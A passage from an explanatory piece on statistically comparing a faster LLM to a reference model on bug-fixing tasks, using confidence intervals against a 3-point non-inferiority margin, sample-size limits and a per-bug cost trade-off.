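| 100 | 180 | −5.7 | −7.7 to −3.8 | shortfall shown |
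| 125 | 155 | −2.1 | −4.1 to −0.2 | undecided |

In the first case, the whole interval lies above −3, so the fast model passes. The company can say that, in its harness and at the tested effort levels, the fast model is less than 3 points worse at fixing bugs in its repositories. The models still had different results on 20% of the bugs. Most of this disagreement is probably chance, because two runs of the same model would differ on 16% of them if the variance between runs is 0.08.

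In the second case, the whole interval lies below −3, so the fast model is worse by more than the margin and the company keeps the reference model. By contrast, *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) detected an average loss of 0.79 points in an optimized model. Although the p-value was about 0.00002, that loss would be well within a 3-point margin.

In the third case, the interval excludes zero but includes −3. The fast model is probably somewhat worse, but the data don't show whether the shortfall exceeds the margin. *Stateful CARS* (2026) gives a real example of an undecided result, from 15 tau-bench tasks with a 10-point margin. The average difference was zero, but two variants of the same configuration moved 13 points in opposite directions. The paper concludes that a proper test would need 10 to 100 times as many tasks.

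More tasks might not help the company much. If the true shortfall is 2.1 points, the company would need about 17,000 tasks for an 80% chance of passing. Adding tasks until the model passes would also invalidate the 5% threshold, unless the company had planned for it at the start.

The company can still decide whether to switch. At the best estimate, extra failures cost $1.07 per bug and the lower price saves $1.50, so switching saves about $0.43 per bug. Over the 90% interval, the result ranges from a loss of $0.55 to a saving of $1.41. The company could reasonably switch based on these estimates, but the fast model's maker couldn't cite the test as evidence of a match.
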